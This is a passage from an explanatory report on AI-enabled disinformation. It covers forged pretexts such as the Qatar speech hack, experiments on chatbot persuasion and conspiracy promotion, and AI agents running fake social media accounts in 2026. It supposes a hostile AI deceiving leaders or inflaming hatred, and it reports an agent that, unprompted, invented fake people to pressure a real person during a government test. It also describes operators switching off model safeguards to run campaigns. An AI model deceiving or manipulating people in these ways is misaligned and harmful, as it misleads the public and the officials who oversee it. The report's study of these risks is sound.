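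The history suggests that the speech was a pretext for the break with Qatar. Egypt had boycotted a conference in Qatar in 1997 after accusing the Qataris of financing Islamist militants, and Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Bahrain had withdrawn their ambassadors for several months in 2014. In June 2017 the governments that broke with Qatar complained about national security, hostile media and Qatari support for Iran, all of which they could have done without the speech. Four days after the break, Saudi Arabia issued a "terror list" of 59 people and 12 groups with links to Qatar, which officials had probably begun compiling earlier. If the American officials were right, one of the four governments had also arranged the provocation itself.

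The hack still gave the public in those countries a fresh reason for anger. It most likely made a break with Qatar easier to justify, and it may have brought the break forward. The Emirati plotters may also have deceived their own allies, but there is no good public evidence of what Saudi, Bahraini or Egyptian leaders privately believed.

A hostile AI that forges a pretext does not have to fool the government that uses it, so the forgery can be crude. But it works only where a government is already looking for an excuse, and that government decides how far to go. The Gulf states chose a blockade, so an AI that wanted them to fire missiles at each other would have failed.

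### Why a quick denial was not enough

A denial is weak evidence when a guilty person would say the same thing. Suppose a Saudi official thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the emir made the speech. Qatar would certainly deny a fake speech, and the official thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that it would regret a real one and blame hackers. The denial then lowers the probability that the speech is real from 50 per cent to 0.8/1.8, or about 44 per cent. Qatar issued its denial after 45 minutes, and issuing it after five would not have changed that figure.

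Evidence from someone other than Qatar would have been more convincing. A foreign ministry, for instance, could have asked people at the event what they heard. But governments that wanted to punish Qatar had little reason to ask. Even an official who accepted that the quotations were false could think they described the emir's real policy fairly well.

By contrast, the Olympic committees that received the Klan letters wanted to compete, so they had a strong motive to believe the threats were fake.

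### A nuclear warning to Israel

Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, does seem to have been fooled. On 20 December 2016, according to a New York Times report relayed by NDTV, a website called AWD News claimed in a headline that Israel's defence minister had threatened to destroy Pakistan with "a nuclear attack" if it sent ground troops to Syria. On 23 December Asif replied on Twitter that Pakistan had nuclear weapons too.

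The story was a poor fake. It quoted Moshe Ya'alon, who was no longer Israel's defence minister. TRT World's *Pakistani defence minister falls victim to fake news* also points out that Israel neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, so an open threat to use them would have broken with long-standing policy. Anyone in Asif's ministry who followed Israeli affairs should have been suspicious. The case is one good example in support of the anonymous expert who rated ministers as vulnerable as ordinary users.

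The exchange went no further after Israel's defence ministry replied on Twitter the next day. The ministry said that Ya'alon had never made the statement and that the stories were "entirely false", according to Dawn's *Khawaja Asif reacts to fake news, Israeli defence ministry clarifies position* (2016).

This denial was no quicker or better supported than Qatar's, but Pakistan had nothing to gain from a nuclear quarrel with Israel and no plan that depended on believing the story. The matter was also easy to drop because neither country had moved any forces. If the two countries had already been on alert, Asif's reply would have been more dangerous than the fake Israeli threat that provoked it, because his threat was real and Israeli officials could have confirmed that a serving minister had made it.

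### Ways to check before acting

A direct line lets leaders ask the supposed sender whether a statement is real. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1963, after some messages took hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. A line might have helped Asif, since Pakistan has no diplomatic relations with Israel and he got his correction in public. It would have added little in the Gulf, where the rulers could already telephone each other. A line also works only if someone answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart.

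Authentication checks whether a message came from the person named on it. With a digital signature, the sender's device uses a secret key to compute a number from the text, and anyone with the matching public key can check that number. If a forger changes a word, the check fails. A valid signature proves that somebody used the key, but not who. The fake speech appeared on the news agency's genuine website, so if the agency had kept its key on the same system, the hackers could have signed the speech too. Keeping the key on a separate device, with an official who reads each text before signing it, would have made that much harder.

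Armed forces protect their most serious orders in a similar way, with codes that a crew checks against its own copy. A forged order to fire, like the one in Clymer's story, would fail unless the forger had the code. An AI inside the system that stores the codes might get them, which is a reason to keep some codes on paper and to require confirmation by a second route.

A second source is useful only if it doesn't depend on the first. Suppose a forger has a 10 per cent chance of fooling each of two intelligence sources. If the sources are independent, the chance of fooling both is 1 per cent. If both rely on the same hacked database, the chance is still 10 per cent, even though the report to the president will list two sources. A web search may not provide an independent check either. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) describes a false story that the United States was moving nuclear weapons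 from Turkey to Romania. Someone who searched for "Romania nuclear weapons" to check the claim found the false story as the first result, above the denials.

Delay gives people time to make these checks. Let p be the probability that a warning is real, D the extra damage from waiting if it is real, and M the damage from a mistaken attack if it is false. If waiting would reveal the truth, it is the better choice whenever

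(1 − p)M > pD.

A leader who is 90 per cent sure of a warning should therefore still wait if a mistaken attack would do ten times as much damage as the delay, because 0.1 × 10 is greater than 0.9 × 1. Weapons that can survive a first strike, such as missiles on submarines, make waiting safer by lowering D. But extra time alone doesn't prevent mistakes. Asif replied three days after the story appeared, and the Gulf states had twelve days to look into the speech.

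### The US–China channel for AI incidents

The United States and China have begun to build a direct line for communicating about dangers from AI. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed it to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026. On 25 September, after Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in Washington, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The Chinese government's wording, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), is nearly identical, but refers to AI where the Americans refer to "super intelligence".

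Neither government has said much about how the channel will work. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country would be a likely reason for an alert. Both governments would first have to make their companies report such incidents, then agree on which ones are serious enough to pass on. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson thinks an incident affecting the command of nuclear weapons should quickly reach both leaders.

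Bessent repeated the plan in a speech on 10 November. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. A news report from Taiwan's UDN, *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, gives 27 November as the date of the next formal talks on AI. Neither government is known to have sent an alert.

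In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent also reports that the two presidents agreed in Shenzhen that a human should be involved in any major military action. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Such a rule would stop an AI from launching an attack by itself, but it offers little protection against an AI that deceives a human decision-maker like Asif or the captain who opens fire in Clymer's story.

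The incident channel has a similar gap. If American officers receive forged signs of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, they will think the signs reveal an invasion plan and may never consider calling a line for AI incidents. An ordinary military line would be more useful to them. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the two countries also agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications. That work may matter more for this danger than the incident channel does.

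The channel is better suited to a real accident, though an alert could meet the same disbelief as Qatar's denial. Australia says that an OpenAI agent broke into a government health portal. If an American AI agent did that to a Chinese ministry, US officials would say that nobody had ordered it, but they would say the same if their spies had been caught. Chinese officials would have more reason to believe the explanation if it arrived before they noticed the break-in, because a government that was spying would have kept quiet.

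## Experiments on how far AI changes minds

The fake speech in Qatar only had to suit a few governments. An AI trying to turn whole populations against each other would have to influence far more people. In experiments, researchers have had tens of thousands of people chat with an AI, mostly about politics. The AI usually changed opinions, and in one direct comparison it changed them more than debate champions and professional canvassers did. But the changes largely faded within months, and few of the experiments measured hatred.

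### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 adults in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted for about nine minutes with a model that argued for a position the researchers had assigned, and then rated their agreement again. The persuasive effect is the difference between this group's average final rating and that of a control group that had no such conversation. It averaged 9.4 points across all the model versions tested.

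GPT-4o changed people's views 41 per cent more by chatting with them than by giving them a 200-word message to read. For the larger GPT-4.5, the difference was 52 per cent. The Russian posts of 2016 were mostly one-way messages, so their weak effects may be a poor guide to the influence of accounts that can hold a conversation.

Larger models were more persuasive, but not by much. If developers use k times as much computing power to train a model, the estimated gain is

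1.59 × log₁₀(k) points,

or about 1.6 points for ten times the computing power and 3.2 for a hundred times. Two versions of GPT-4o that were about the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently afterwards.

The researchers also trained models to persuade. They built a second model that predicted how much each reply would change the listener's mind, had the chatbot draft at least twelve replies at every turn, and sent the one with the highest score. This added 2.3 points to the effect of open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. A small model from Meta's Llama family went from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with one version of GPT-4o. A hostile person therefore doesn't need the most advanced AI, and no developer can switch off a small model on somebody's laptop.

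Personal targeting added surprisingly little. Some models knew the participant's first rating and the reasons for it, and others had also learned from data on people's age, gender and politics. Targeting added 0.4 points on average, and no method added more than one point. This counts against the prediction that AI will win people over by tailoring falsehoods to each reader, at least when the AI has only this sort of information.

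Models told to provide information and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only "Be as persuasive as you can". Professional fact-checkers and a second AI rated 81 per cent of the claims as accurate overall, but accuracy fell as persuasion rose. In the more persuasive version of GPT-4o, 78 per cent of claims were accurate under other instructions, but only 62 per cent were when it was told to use information. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, with nearly 30 per cent of its claims inaccurate.

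The false claims may not have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told a Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims but did not persuade people any better. Perhaps a model that has to keep producing evidence runs out of good evidence.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared newer models with human persuaders on ten British policy questions. The humans included 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, 19 professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for a £1,000 prize. Participants did not know whether they were chatting with a person or an AI.

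| Human persuaders | Average shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament's top performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Among participants who initially opposed the policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI. Between 24 and 34 per cent did so after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

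Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from writing a lot very quickly. It replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to a debater's speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had spent eight hours studying its methods. Under those limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37.

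The debaters couldn't paste in prepared text, as a campaign office would, and they couldn't speak, so the contest is somewhat weaker evidence about the real world. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compared an older chatbot with a video of a teacher explaining why she supported an immigration policy. Among 5,198 participants, the two were about equally persuasive, immediately and five weeks later. But unlike a video, the AI can answer thousands of people at once, each with a different objection.

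The AI also increased charitable donations more than professional canvassers did. Participants in another experiment could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after chatting with either an AI or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a chat about something else, the canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

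### Persuading people of things that are false

People find it hard to tell when a persuasive AI is misleading them. In the contest with debaters, the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether the participant thought their partner had lied. Participants also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this more directly on 3,996 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued either for it or against it. A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100 when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The sizes of the two effects were not statistically significantly different. The ordinary GPT-4o,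 with OpenAI's safeguards in place, promoted conspiracy theories just as readily and nearly as effectively.

Instructing the model to use only accurate arguments cut the increase in belief to 4.6 points. In some conversations the model presented the facts and ended up arguing against the theory it was supposed to promote. In others it used true but suggestive details and left out the context, which is much harder for a fact-checker to catch than a false claim.

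Among the newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points when told to. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 usually refused or argued the other side, and belief fell by 14 points. So developers can build a model that resists such instructions, but this doesn't help against someone who removes the safeguards from an open-weight model.

After the model without safeguards had argued for a theory, a second conversation corrected its false claims, and participants then believed the theory less than they had at the start. However, the correction came immediately and answered exactly what the first model had said. The victims of a real campaign might wait weeks for a rebuttal, or never see it.

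Participants were also more cautious in public than in private, perhaps because they worried about looking foolish. When a model had argued against a theory, the share willing to post in support of the theory on social media fell by about 24 percentage points. When a model had argued for a theory, that share rose by at most 9 points, and none of the increases was statistically significant. An AI could post the claims itself from fake accounts, but people would trust those posts less than a friend's.

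### Why opinions may hardly move outside an experiment

Studies of election campaigns give good reason to doubt how far AI can change minds. The political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman argued in 2018 that campaign contact has almost no effect on whom Americans vote for in general elections. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people are vigilant rather than gullible, because they compare a claim with what they already believe and consider who is making it. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but regards their effect on public opinion as an open question.

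The experiments also paid people for their attention. A participant who has agreed to discuss immigration for £12 an hour will probably read 294 words about it, whereas someone who sees the same text on their phone can scroll past. Hackenburg and colleagues raise this problem in both the 2025 experiments and the contest with debaters.

AI's persuasive effect fades with time. In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Researchers contacted participants in the contest with debaters again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

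A simple calculation shows how much these limits matter. Suppose that an AI reaches a large population, that 2 per cent of the people it reaches hold a conversation that moves them by 10 points, and that a third of the shift lasts. The average lasting shift is then

0.02 × 10 × ⅓ ≈ 0.067 points

on a scale of 100. If only a seventh lasts, as the September follow-up suggests, the average is below 0.03 points. No ordinary opinion poll could detect either change.

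The result depends heavily on the 2 per cent, which is only an assumption. About 30 per cent of the population would have to hold such a conversation to produce an average lasting shift of one point. A stranger's account is unlikely to draw in that many people. But hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, so an AI running inside a popular chatbot would get their attention far more easily. It would still have to bring up the subject without making users suspicious, and the developer might notice what it was telling them.

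The calculation also assumes that only lasting change matters. A shift that fades by polling day is useless to a political party, but the chain letters in Myanmar could work even if people believed them for only a few days. Researchers do not yet know whether repeated conversations sustain an effect or make it grow.

Mercier's argument about sources seems weaker for these conversations than for advertising. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) tested whether people would resist a model more if they thought a Chinese company, rather than an American one, had made it. The perceived origin made no difference to how persuasive the model was. People who are generally wary of strangers can still fail to check 37 claims in 15 minutes.

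### Moving people who already agree

Some researchers have measured what people do as well as what they think. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

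The methods that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Of the eight methods tested, giving people information about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but raised signatures the least. Opinions changed mainly among participants who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already agreed with it. The radio drama Paluck studied in Rwanda also changed people's behaviour but not most of their beliefs.

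An AI could gain many extra signatures even if few people talked to it. If it reached 10 million people and 2 per cent of them talked to it, it would have 200,000 conversations. At the lower rate of 12.8 percentage points, those would produce about 25,600 extra signatures. The rate would probably be lower among people who aren't paid to chat. Signing also takes only a minute and carries no risk of prison, so it would be a mistake to apply the same percentage to violence.

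### Hatred and willingness to do harm

The experiments above measured opinions, beliefs and small actions, not affective polarisation or willingness to hurt people. An ethics committee would probably not approve an experiment that tried to increase either. The closest evidence from human subjects comes mostly from studies that tried to make them less hostile.

In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) had American partisans talk to a chatbot playing a typical member of the other party. Many people avoid such conversations with a human. On average, participants found three minutes with a real opponent about as unpleasant as nearly ten minutes of thinking about their own death, and three minutes with a chatbot about as unpleasant as five minutes of it.

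In one experiment, Democrats who talked for ten minutes to a chatbot playing a Republican then rated their warmth towards Republicans at 29 out of 100, compared with 17 for those who spent the time debating cats and dogs with a chatbot. In another, a five-minute chat with a chatbot representing a political opponent raised the share of people who chose to talk to a real opponent from 61 to 67 per cent. But most of the extra warmth disappeared within a week. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) found that chatbots also reduced polarisation when they defied expectations, for instance by playing an opponent who agreed with the participant.

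The chatbots in the study of warmth were not very accurate. The one playing a Republican was less friendly to green products than real Republicans are. It still helped because Democrats had imagined Republicans to be even further from their own views. A hostile AI could seek the opposite result by playing an opponent who was worse than people expected. Nobody in these experiments tried that, but the Internet Research Agency's fake Texans and fake Muslims show that the idea is easy to think of.

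Changing a false belief about a group can also change feelings towards it. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, reports an experiment on 1,224 Americans who believed at least one such theory. Participants either talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet or were placed in one of two comparison groups. The ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, supported the research (ADL, 2025). The chatbot lowered belief in the theory by 13 points compared with a chat about working from home. It didn't change the average participant's attitude to Jews, but among the 266 people who began with an unfavourable view, favourability rose by 7 points out of 100, and about half of the immediate change seemed to remain a month later.

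This result suggests that antisemitic theories help to cause prejudice, so an AI that spread them might increase it. Rabb and colleagues cite a British experiment in which reading a conspiracy theory about Jews and the attacks of 11 September 2001 made people more prejudiced. It had only 57 participants and did not involve an AI. The danger is plausible given this experiment and the finding that models can raise belief in conspiracy theories about as easily as they lower it. But nobody has shown in a single experiment that an AI can make people believe a false conspiracy theory and become more prejudiced as a result.

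There is even less evidence on violence. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) asked people about their support for political violence after the American activist Charlie Kirk was murdered in September 2025. AI conversations that debunked conspiracy theories about the murder had no effect on this support, but it was already so low that it could fall little further. An experiment of this kind can't show whether an AI could increase support for violence.

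*AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (2026) studied AI agents that other agents tried to persuade. Afterwards, the targeted agents gave more hostile answers about their opponents and reported more willingness to go to war. Their support for violent protest also rose slightly above that of a comparison group. Agents' questionnaire answers are weak evidence about people. The results may matter more for agents that people trust to act for them, since those agents might be easier for a hostile AI to influence than their owners.

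### Using the same ability to reduce conflict

In 2024 the psychologist Thomas Costello and others published the experiments that started much of this work. Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories* reports that more than 3,000 people wrote down a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it before talking to an AI. According to Rabb and colleagues, belief in the theories fell by 16.8 points in one experiment and 12.3 in the other. Later studies found that the effect came mainly from the facts the AI supplied, and that it persisted when participants thought they were talking to a human expert.

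Facts are scarce in the first days after a shocking event, which is when a false accusation could do the most harm. So the experiment after Kirk's murder tested debunking within about a week, on 1,042 people who held conspiracy theories about it. An earlier experiment tested it on 472 people in the days after a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump in July 2024. In both, talking to a chatbot about the theories lowered belief by about 7 points compared with chatting about something else. The chatbot also lowered belief more than a list of the known facts did. When almost nothing was known about Trump's attacker, the chatbot relied less on evidence and more often advised people to wait for more.

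There were some signs of a longer effect. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, people who had talked to the debunking chatbot were less likely to think the truth about a second attempt would stay hidden. But people who had discussed Kirk's murder with it were no less likely than others to believe conspiracy theories about a later attack on a church.

Debunking, like propaganda, requires people who are willing to talk. That may be harder for debunkers to get, since committed believers could decide that the chatbot is part of the plot. An exploratory reading of the conversations in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), a study of 336 people, suggested that some participants with extreme views held to them more firmly when a chatbot disagreed. The antisemitism experiment found that debunking helped less among the most committed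 believers, but it did not find a general backlash.

AI can also help groups agree. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind published tests of a system called the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) explains that it uses two models. One reads the participants' opinions and drafts several statements for the group, and the other predicts how strongly people would endorse each draft. Participants then criticise the chosen statement, and the system revises it.

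The researchers tested the system on 5,734 people in Britain, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators more than 56 per cent of the time. Their views also converged more than in discussions without a mediator, and the revised statements included the minority's criticisms. Such a tool could hinder a hostile AI that depended on people quarrelling.

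Later work has been more cautious. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a study in which some groups were much less willing to take part in a discussion if an AI was involved. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that an AI mediator can read thousands of opinions, but participants must still find time to write their own and answer other people's. Critics also question whether agreement is the right goal, since a system that rewards it may hide a real conflict of interests. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) suggests that a mediator could instead state clearly what a group agrees and disagrees on, and leave the disagreements to a vote or negotiation.

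A mediator also needs to be trustworthy, because it decides how to word what everyone else has said. A misaligned AI mediator could make two sides look further apart than they were, and neither side would have much reason to read the other's original comments.

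## AI agents running fake accounts in 2026

Participants in the persuasion experiments were paid to listen to chatbots, but a fake account on social media has to win people's attention. In 2026 several groups used AI agents that could write posts, answer strangers and run an account with little human help. The agents managed large numbers of accounts, but there is no good public evidence that they changed many people's minds. That summer, during a British government test, an agent invented fake people to put pressure on a real person, although nobody had told it to.

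### The campaigns reported in September

On 18 September 2026 the New York Times reported that Iran, China and two groups in Israel had used AI agents to run fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok. According to a reprint of the article, *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), the operators downloaded Chinese open-weight models, built agents from them and, in most cases, switched off the safeguards that normally stop a model from creating a fake account. Hundreds of agents then opened accounts, filled them with false posts about politics and coordinated the messages. This was one of the first times that agents built on Chinese models had handled every stage of an influence campaign.

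All of this comes from unnamed American officials and security researchers, as does the claim that the Iranian and Chinese governments backed two of the campaigns. They called the campaigns crude. News' *Iran, China used AI agents in novel influence campaigns* (2026) points out that the campaigns still mattered because they showed that freely available models can do work that used to need many people.

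The Iranian campaign is the best documented. Its accounts posed as ordinary Americans in big cities, spread memes against the Republican Party and tagged journalists and politicians. They had nearly 80,000 followers. Three weeks before the Times article, Meta announced that it had removed what is very probably the same network. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) reports that Meta took down four Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts run from Iran, with roughly 79,400 followers. The accounts' invented owners included activists, students and graphic designers in Washington, San Diego and Atlanta.

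Meta and the officials describe the same targets, topics and number of followers, but Meta is more cautious about the role of AI. JNS's *Meta removes 35 accounts of Iranian-linked network targeting US users* quotes Meta as finding that "some" of the content was AI-generated. A few people with an image generator could have run 35 accounts by hand. Meta also wrote more generally that automated systems now use AI to make and distribute posts with "minimal human intervention", and it mentioned Iranian and Israeli campaigns that used AI. The officials may well be right that agents ran the Iranian accounts, but outsiders cannot check this.

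The campaign attracted nearly twice as many followers as an earlier Iranian one, with far fewer accounts. The Record reports that Meta had removed about 300 accounts and pages in the earlier case, and that their Instagram personas had 41,000 followers and hardly any engagement from real users. The number of accounts is therefore a poor guide to a campaign's audience, and the number of followers is not a very good guide to its influence. Meta called the newer campaign's engagement "meaningful but limited", and none of the prominent politicians and news outlets its operators wrote to agreed to work with them.

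Far less is public about the Chinese campaign, but one of the two Israeli operators, IntelEye, has described its own work. IntelEye is a Tel Aviv company founded in 2023 by former employees of the spyware firm NSO Group. According to The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026), co-founder Maor Sellek said the company had bought 10,000 accounts and handed them to agents built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Only about 1,000 of the accounts worked. The agents left comments to get people to engage, but had little success. Sellek called this "defensive research" into how people might misuse such models and said that IntelEye does not run influence campaigns.

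An unnamed American security official told the Times that the agents had created thousands of accounts themselves. If Sellek is right, IntelEye's agents never had to pass the checks platforms run on new accounts, which are closer than those they can run on existing accounts' activity. Ynet reports that Meta saw an apparent attempt to create fake accounts on several platforms, and that its automated systems removed most of them. Sellek conceded that IntelEye should have told the platforms about what the company called an experiment, though that label made no difference to an Israeli voter arguing with one of the accounts.

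The accounts posted both for and against Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, in the months before a national election. Operators in Houston and Myanmar had also written to both sides, but Sellek said that here the model chose the topics and wrote the comments without direct human involvement. If so, no person decided what it would say to real voters on either side. Nothing suggests that it was trying to divide Israelis. It could have produced the same comments by looking for subjects that people like to argue about.

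IntelEye's poor results also give some evidence of how many people will talk to an unknown account, which the persuasion experiments could not show. The company's agents tried to start conversations and apparently got few. But the company has an obvious reason to play down its success.

### How a swarm differs from older bots

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) describe a more capable kind of campaign in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared objective while varying what they write, adapt as people respond, need little human oversight, and can work on several platforms.

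Older bots mostly repeated a script on a schedule. If a bot complained about a factory and somebody replied that the factory had closed years ago, the bot would post the same complaint again. An AI agent could admit the mistake, choose a better example and remember a month later that this person knows about factories. It could also stay in a local group for a year, talking mainly about football and potholes, before it brought up politics.

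Schroeder, Cha and colleagues worry most about false consensus. People often judge a claim by how many others seem to believe it, which is reasonable when the others have made up their minds independently. Suppose that a reader thinks a rumour is as likely to be true as false, and that a stranger is 1.5 times as likely to repeat it if it is true. After hearing it from ten independent strangers, the reader should multiply the odds by 1.5 ten times:

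1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58,

which raises the probability from 50 to about 98 per cent. If one operator controls all ten accounts, the reader has really heard from one stranger, and the probability should be at most 60 per cent. Bots have long exploited this mistake, but readers can often spot ten accounts that use the same words. They will find it much harder if each account has its own history, tone and reasons.

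A swarm could also give each community a different false consensus. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues suggest that agents could tailor misleading stories to each group's language and fears to keep the groups apart. This is the closest their paper comes to the argument about a hostile AI. Such stories would influence social norms, which changed more readily than private beliefs in Paluck's Rwanda study.

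Exposing fake accounts might not undo the damage. Some operators may even welcome exposure, since people who learn that many accounts are fake may start dismissing real opponents as bots. A swarm could also harass a journalist or an official into withdrawing from public life well before anyone established that the critics were fake. The paper also raises the possibility of operators planting stories for chatbots to learn from and repeat.

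Schroeder, Cha and colleagues present these harms as conditional and have little direct evidence for some of them. They cite the small measured effect of Russia's Internet Research Agency in 2016 as an example of the limits of campaigns that rely on human labour, but the limit may have been the audience. An AI could have written a thousand times as many tweets for the same small, mostly Republican audience and changed just as few votes. To change more, it would have had to reach people who did not already agree with its message.

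### How autonomous the campaigns were

*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, October 2026), a paper about risks in Africa, divides AI campaigns into four levels of autonomy. The last column of the table below compares those levels with the evidence from 2026.

| Level | What the AI does | What people do | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted content | Writes, translates or varies messages | Plan the campaign and run the accounts | Common: Meta finds AI in virtually every network it removes |
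| Coordinated fake personas | Helps many accounts keep different identities and push related messages | Direct most of the activity | The Iranian network, as Meta describes it |
| Adaptive campaigns | Changes messages or targets as people respond, and coordinates accounts | Supervise less closely | Possibly the campaigns reported in September |
| Goal-revising swarms | Also changes its intermediate objectives and redistributes tasks | Little after the start | No known case |

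It is unclear whether IntelEye's agents count as a swarm. They apparently chose their own topics, so people were directing very little. But a swarm must also learn from the responses it gets, and there is no public evidence that these agents changed their approach when people ignored them. A thousand accounts that wrote different comments but never learned would not be a swarm, even though they would have more autonomy than the Iranian network Meta described.

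The same month, the Israeli watchdog FakeReporter exposed a network that looks simpler. According to Ynetnews' *Ben-Gvir's secret online army?*, the watchdog alleged that more than 100 profiles with AI-generated pictures were promoting the far-right party Otzma Yehudit and attacking its rivals and allies. The researchers suspected that AI was operating the accounts because their messages were so uniform, a sign of automation that a swarm would try to avoid.

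Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues conclude there is no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms of AI agents running influence operations at scale. They expect mixed teams of people and AI to come first. A language model can write fifty versions of a rumour, but a local activist knows which one people will believe and already has friends who trust her.

Their work on Africa also shows why an AI that writes well in English may be much less dangerous elsewhere. Models perform worse in many African languages, which makes fake personas there easier to recognise, but automated moderation is also worse in those languages. Low internet access also limits campaigns. About 36 per cent of people in the region used the internet in 2025, compared with 74 per cent worldwide, and radio was still the most widely used source of news across the 38 countries in one survey.

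However, the people who are online include many journalists, civil servants and politicians. They may mistake a false consensus on their phones for national opinion and repeat it on the radio, where listeners cannot examine the accounts that started it. A campaign could therefore influence a government without reaching most of the population.

### Reach and effect in the American midterms

A campaign's reach can depend heavily on people, as it did before the midterm elections of November 2026. On 20 October, a Russian operation that researchers call Storm-1516, which stages fake videos, published two that made a false accusation against a Democratic candidate for the Senate. According to KPBS's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026), the videos first appeared on X on a month-old account with few followers. Fifteen accounts that the propaganda researcher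 Darren Linvill identified as bots immediately shared the post. About twelve hours later, three accounts with large followings posted one of the videos. One of the two had roughly 857,000 views within 24 hours.

The operators probably used AI to make the videos. Linvill says they often film real actors and swap the actors' faces. The large accounts seem to have done more than the bots to find the video an audience. Researchers said all three large accounts had spread Storm-1516's stories before, and one had advertised for paid partnerships on X. The video had most of a day to circulate before X suspended the first account and one of the large ones, and the other two took down their posts.

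Its effect on voters is unknown. "It is hard to persuade anybody of anything, ever," Linvill said, though he thinks such videos can reinforce what people already believe. Lisa Kaplan, whose company Alethea counted the views, thinks that Russian campaigns in the last weeks of an election try to affect who votes by causing anger or fear. Neither idea can be tested by counting views, which include repeat views and views by people who laughed at the video.

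UA.News' *2026 U.S. Elections*, which summarises a New York Times article, describes an analysis by Cyabra, a company that sells social media monitoring. Cyabra examined about 274,000 posts by 168,000 accounts between 31 August and 19 October, covering six election campaigns in five states. About one post in nine looked inauthentic, and Cyabra judged about 19,300 accounts to be fake or coordinated. In Georgia, bots wrote one in four replies to posts by the candidates for governor. But real users drew 99.8 per cent of all views on X.

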